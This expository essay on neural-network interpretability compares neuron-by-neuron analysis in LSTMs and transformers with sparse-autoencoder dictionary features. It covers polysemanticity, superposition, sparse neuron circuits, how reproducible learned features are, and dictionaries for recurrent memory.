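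A rotation test would be easy to run on the famous LSTMs because it needs no retraining. Researchers would record a layer's activity, rotate it at random, and compare the best score among the original units with the best among the rotated ones. Suppose one unit in a layer of 512 tracks quotations perfectly, and all the units vary independently and by equal amounts. The best original unit then has a correlation of 1 with quotations, while the best rotated unit typically has a correlation of about 0.14.

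The gap will be smaller if activity varies along only a few dimensions. Running the test for many properties would show whether quotations are an exception or whether LSTM units generally line up with properties people can name.

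## The later case against neuron-by-neuron analysis

In the early 2020s, researchers developed an argument against interpreting neurons one at a time, mainly for image classifiers and transformers. Its first premise is that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so no single description fits them. Its second is that a network's features, meaning the properties it represents, are directions in the space of activity that need not line up with neurons. If both are true, individual neurons are the wrong objects to study, because they are no more meaningful than other directions.

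### How the argument developed

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, accepted both premises but didn't draw that conclusion. They studied InceptionV1, an image classifier, in which one neuron responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images optimised to activate the neuron contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so it wasn't responding to something subtle that cats and cars share. Such neurons make a network's connections hard to interpret, because if two connected neurons have five meanings each, the connection between them represents 25 pairs of meanings.

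Olah and colleagues also traced how some neurons came to respond to both cars and dogs. A neuron in a middle layer detected cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spread the car signal over several neurons that mostly detected dogs, even though it had already separated cars from dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons for other uses.

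Even so, after thousands of hours of studying neurons, they believed that neurons, or in some cases other directions in activation space, were typically understandable. Their evidence was much stronger than a passage of text coloured by a neuron's activation. For neurons that detect curves, they tested artificial images and rotated real ones until the neuron for the next orientation responded instead. They also set weights by hand that largely reproduced the neurons' behaviour.

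Elhage and colleagues then used their toy model to explain why a network might mix features. Their evidence that real networks do this was indirect. They argued that the model's predictions fit what researchers had observed, such as layers with both clean and polysemantic neurons. They were much less sure that the model's geometry would carry over to real networks.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Towards Monosemanticity* that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". One neuron in their small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Olah was also an author of the earlier paper, but that paper examined an image classifier, so the difference between the networks may explain some of the change in view.

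Bricken and colleagues had also tried to train networks with neurons that each represented a single feature, and found that neurons could stay polysemantic even without superposition. Suppose four features are equally common, exactly one is present at a time, and each predicts a different next token. The network has one neuron, which is either on or off.

| The neuron fires for | What the network can predict | Average loss |
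| --- | --- | --- |
| One feature | The right token a quarter of the time, otherwise a guess among three | ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82 |
| Two features | Always a guess between two tokens | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |

The mixed neuron gives better predictions, so training favours it. The example uses the usual loss for language models, including recurrent ones. There is therefore reason to expect mixed neurons even without superposition, although the example is simpler than a real layer, which has many neurons with graded values.

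### Neurons and dictionary features compared

Bricken and colleagues looked for features with a sparse autoencoder. They applied it to the 512 neurons in the feedforward layer of a one-layer transformer, and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features. The autoencoder approximates the layer's activity `x` as

`x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …`

Each `d` is a fixed direction, and each `f` is the nonnegative strength of one feature. Training reduces the approximation error plus a penalty on the total strength of the features, so most features are inactive on any given token.

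In the study by Bricken and colleagues, one author rated neurons and features without being told which was which. The ratings covered 412 ranges of activity from 162 neurons and features. The study sampled the full range of activity because many polysemantic neurons seem to respond to only one thing when judged by the examples that activate them most strongly.

| Measure | Neurons | Dictionary features |
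| --- | --- | --- |
| Median human rating, out of 14 | 0 | 12 |
| Average accuracy when a language model used a description to predict which tokens are promoted (guessing gives 50%) | 58% | 74% |
| Median correlation with the closest match in a second transformer | 0.46 | 0.72 |

A rating of 0 meant that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about the neuron. Readers found no description for at least five in six of the LSTM units, so the two kinds of network may be similarly hard to interpret, but the criteria differ too much to compare the results reliably. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez read only each unit's five strongest triggers, so their figure of 16% would probably be lower under this stricter method.

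The human ratings are strong evidence that these features are easier to describe than these neurons, even though the only rater was an author. The comparison left out 460 of the 4,096 features because they were inactive or extremely rare. The last row of the table also slightly favors the features, since each had eight times as many candidates for its closest match.

Automated scores are weaker evidence. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) also uses them to report that dictionary features are more interpretable than neurons on average. But when Bricken and colleagues fitted a dictionary to a transformer with shuffled weights, its features had a higher median automated score than those of the trained transformer. Many of the shuffled transformer's features responded to a single token, which makes them easy to describe. The human ratings were higher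 for the trained transformer.

The choice of examples also affects automated scores. Bills and colleagues (2023) introduced a method in which one language model describes a neuron in another and then predicts that neuron's activity. According to Bricken and colleagues, Bills and colleagues scored the predictions on a mixture of top examples and random text. For a rarely active feature, this mainly tests whether the description can distinguish strong activity from none, so a high score doesn't rule out other meanings at lower activity.

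The dictionary can also be used to test directly whether features line up with neurons. One feature responded to Hebrew text, but its correlation with the most similar neuron was only 0.1, and no neuron had Hebrew among its top examples. In a comment published with the paper, Neel Nanda described a replication on another one-layer transformer. For 4% of the features, a single neuron each accounted well for the feature's direction, and for another 4%, two to ten neurons did. The other 92% involved many neurons. Nanda still found statistical signs of a privileged basis, so a layer's axes can be special even if few features lie along them.

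### What the recurrent work anticipated

Karpathy's 2015 description of the hidden state as "largely distributed" sounds like an early version of this case. By 2019, there was also evidence from recurrent networks that combinations of units matter. Bau and colleagues found that removing five directions damaged translation about as much as removing 50 top-ranked units, and Donnelly and Roegiest showed that a classifier could predict sentiment almost as well without the sentiment neuron.

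But an unreadable unit isn't necessarily polysemantic, because it may track a single property that nobody has thought to name. Almost none of the long-timescale units in the English LSTM have a known function, and we can't tell whether each has one meaning or several. To show that a unit is polysemantic, researchers have to identify at least two unrelated things that activate it, as Olah and colleagues did with cats and cars. Ming and colleagues found single LSTM units that responded to sets of words, such as "buy" and "sell", but those two words are closely related. Unit 23 of the small nested-agreement network mixed three separate facts, but Lakretz and colleagues didn't report this until 2021, and all three facts concerned grammatical number.

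A distributed code doesn't imply superposition either. A property spread evenly over 4,096 units still takes up only one dimension, and the network could spread another 4,095 properties over the same units before any of their directions had to overlap. Redundancy may count against superposition, because a network that keeps several copies of a signal doesn't seem to be short of space. The random sets of 100 units that predicted sentiment well could have reflected one widely spread direction or many copies, and Donnelly and Roegiest's tests don't distinguish between the two.

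Two surveys from 2026 explicitly distinguish polysemanticity from superposition. Shi and colleagues define superposition by the feature directions, because rotating non-overlapping features is enough to make neurons polysemantic. Their definition requires that the directions overlap and that a specified kind of decoder can recover each feature accurately. Counting unreadable units doesn't test either condition. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, lists polysemanticity among the field's basic concepts but superposition among its hypotheses.

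Even in transformers, superposition is harder to demonstrate than polysemanticity. Gurnee and colleagues (2023) used classifiers restricted to a few neurons, and Bricken and colleagues describe the results as compelling examples of features that "may be in superposition". This is a much weaker claim than a rate for typical neurons would be.

The recurrent studies therefore included the warning about single units before the later work did, but not the explanation that networks have more concepts to represent than dimensions. Arora and colleagues trace the idea that concepts need not align with neurons to Smolensky in 1986, the year of Hinton's work on distributed representations. Barez and colleagues describe a study from 1991, 24 years before Karpathy's post, in which Elman found the main directions of variation in a recurrent network's hidden state and followed the state along them as the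 network read a sentence.

### Did the recurrent studies influence the later argument?

Citations give some evidence of whether the earlier studies that anticipated this argument also influenced it, though researchers may know work that they don't cite. *Zoom In* cites Karpathy and colleagues' paper, the sentiment neuron paper, Donnelly and Roegiest's reply, and Morcos and colleagues' study of single directions. It doesn't cite the English agreement study or the two studies of translation networks, which had some of the best evidence on how recurrent networks spread information over units.

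The list appears to follow the order of citation in the essay. Donnelly and Roegiest come just after several papers on meaningful neurons and just before papers that question whether image networks recognise more than texture. Olah and colleagues therefore probably cited them as sceptics who thought earlier reports of meaningful neurons were mistaken. *Zoom In* argued against that view, so Olah and colleagues seem to have known this criticism from the recurrent literature and initially resisted it.

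Bricken and colleagues cite interpretable neurons in recurrent networks to support the premise that features are directions. A neuron is a direction, the one along its own axis, so an interpretable neuron is evidence that some directions are interpretable. They say that individual neurons sometimes match features "by happy circumstances". For their method, they cite earlier work that found sparse structure in word embeddings, the vectors that represent words. Barez and colleagues trace sparse autoencoders to decades of research on sparse coding.

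The evidence suggests that the recurrent studies did more to encourage people to look inside networks than to shape the case against analyzing them neuron by neuron. Barez and colleagues count Karpathy and colleagues' paper as part of the history of mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal mechanisms, although it predates the term. They also note that research on language and on vision often developed separately, which may be why *Zoom In* missed the agreement and translation studies.

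### Sparse circuits made of neurons

In 2026, Arora and colleagues challenged the belief that neurons are a poor basis for tracing what a model does. They found that about 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of Llama 3.1 8B's preference for the right verb form, and that dictionary features gave circuits of about the same size and quality. This result depended on two changes to the usual method.

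The first was where Arora and colleagues measured neurons. They used the neurons' own activity, just before a matrix mixes it together to produce the feedforward layer's output, whereas earlier comparisons had used that output. This accounts for the hundredfold difference in circuit size mentioned earlier.

The second was how they ranked neurons. The model has about 459,000 feedforward neurons at each token, too many to ablate one at a time for every sentence, so researchers estimate their effects. They multiply the change in a neuron's activity between two sentences by the rate at which a small change in that activity affects the answer. For example, if activity falls from 0.9 to 0.1 when a plural subject becomes singular, and each unit of activity adds 2 to the preference for the plural verb, the neuron's score is 1.6.

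The effect per unit of activity can vary between the two sentences. The usual method, Integrated Gradients, averages the effect over several steps between the sentences, which took ten backward passes through the network here. Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which temporarily replaces each nonlinear step with a linear one that gives the same result on the sentence being studied, and needs only one backward pass. They used this simplified model only for ranking and tested the circuits in the original model. With Integrated Gradients, circuits of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits of dictionary features, but RelP eliminated the difference.

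Arora and colleagues ranked neurons and dictionary features by estimated effect in the same way, and tested both kinds of circuit on sentences they hadn't used for the ranking. Their comparison is therefore good evidence that neurons can be as useful as dictionary features for tracing agreement. Finding some influential neurons would be unsurprising on its own, since researchers who rank hundreds of thousands of them will always find a few. Neurons also reproduce the layer's activity exactly, while a dictionary leaves an error that nobody has interpreted.

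The result doesn't show that the neurons are monosemantic, because a sparse circuit for one task can include polysemantic neurons. A neuron might respond to both plural nouns and Korean text, for example. On English sentences about parents and managers, only its response to plural nouns would affect the verb, so it could be a simple part of the agreement circuit. A researcher who studied only those sentences would never see its response to Korean. The same caution applies to the number units in the LSTMs.

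Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 influential neurons, then hand-picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Changing the activity of five of the groups changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the "Texas" group made it name the capitals of other states. In a test of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

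This is causal evidence for some readable neurons, but the 23 were a selected 9%, so they don't show how common readable neurons are. Unlike Karpathy, Arora and colleagues reported how many neurons they chose from. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### How reproducible are dictionary features?

Dictionary features also have a selection problem. The best-known example in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) is a feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers say they chose this feature and three others for being easy to interpret, and that the four aren't representative of the whole dictionary. Their largest dictionary had about 34 million features, 65% of which were inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens.

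A more basic problem is that repeating the training can produce different features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries trained on different amounts of activity from the same model, matching features one to one with those in a dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder on the model Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features had a strict match after 5 million tokens of training, and 29% after 50 million.

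The dictionaries trained on less data nevertheless reconstructed the model's activity nearly as well as the one trained on 500 million tokens, and their automated interpretability scores were sometimes higher. A dictionary can therefore be readable and preserve most of the model's behaviour even if another training run would produce mostly different features.

Ghosh and colleagues summarise earlier work that may explain this. Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries trained on the same data from different random starting points learned substantially different features. Gerasimov and colleagues replied that the features that differ between runs carry little information about the model's activity or predictions. These features also fall within small subspaces that do recur between runs, so the subspaces may be real even if the choice of axes within them is partly arbitrary.

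A purely linear network poses the same problem for single units, because any change of axes gives an equally good description. Sparse autoencoders choose axes by favouring sparse activity, but this doesn't always single out one set. Neurons have fixed axes within a trained network, although separate training runs can produce different neurons. Korznikov and colleagues found that largely random dictionaries score almost as well as trained ones, which is another reason not to assume that the network must have learned a feature because it is readable.

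### Dictionaries for recurrent state

Recurrent language models have returned in new designs such as Mamba, RWKV and Gated DeltaNet, and researchers have begun to apply dictionaries to them. Early work on Mamba and RWKV analysed the vectors that a layer produces. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) instead studied the memory that the layer carries from one token to the next.

In Gated DeltaNet, this memory is a matrix. At each token, the network computes a key `k` and a value `v`, and writes their outer product, in which each entry is one number from `k` times one from `v`. With `k = (1, 2)` and `v = (3, 1)`, the write is:

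| | First entry of v | Second entry of v |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First entry of k | 3 | 1 |
| Second entry of k | 6 | 2 |

Later tokens read the memory with a query. If the memory holds only this write, the result is `v` multiplied by the dot product of the query and the key. The query (1, 0) therefore retrieves (3, 1), while (2, −1) retrieves nothing because it is perpendicular to the key. A single matrix entry is an unnatural unit to interpret, since one write can change every entry and a query can combine several of them.

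Each unit in an LSTM also has its own forget gate, which makes mixed units harder to maintain. Gated DeltaNet's forget gate is a single number that scales the whole matrix, so this update lacks that pressure towards clean units, though other parts of the layer may still favour particular axes.

Young trained dictionaries whose features have the same shape as a single write, then tested whether a feature could replace the model's own write at positions where the feature was active. At 92.4% of 4,851 such positions in Qwen3.5-0.8B, the replacement changed the final predictions less than deleting the write did. The figure for a small Mamba-2 model was 88.1%. Inserting a random feature usually did more damage than deleting the write, so the direction of the chosen feature matters.

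Deletion is a weak baseline, however, and the method did no better than chance in a larger Qwen model. Only 316 of the 2,048 features in the main dictionary remained active on the test data. Some can be described briefly; one, for example, responds to punctuation next to the numbers in a list. Fewer than 1% of features closely matched a feature in a dictionary trained from another random starting point, although the number of features of each broad type was fairly stable. These features are therefore far less reproducible than the number-tracking mechanism that Lakretz and colleagues found in 19 of 20 Italian LSTMs.

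The dictionary studies discussed here used transformers and newer recurrent models, not the LSTMs with the famous units. The same method could be applied to the English agreement network without changing its gates or hidden state. If the number features had nearly all their weight on units 776 and 988, that would confirm that those axes are special. The method could also suggest meanings for the long-timescale units that nobody has described, if the same features appeared in repeated runs.
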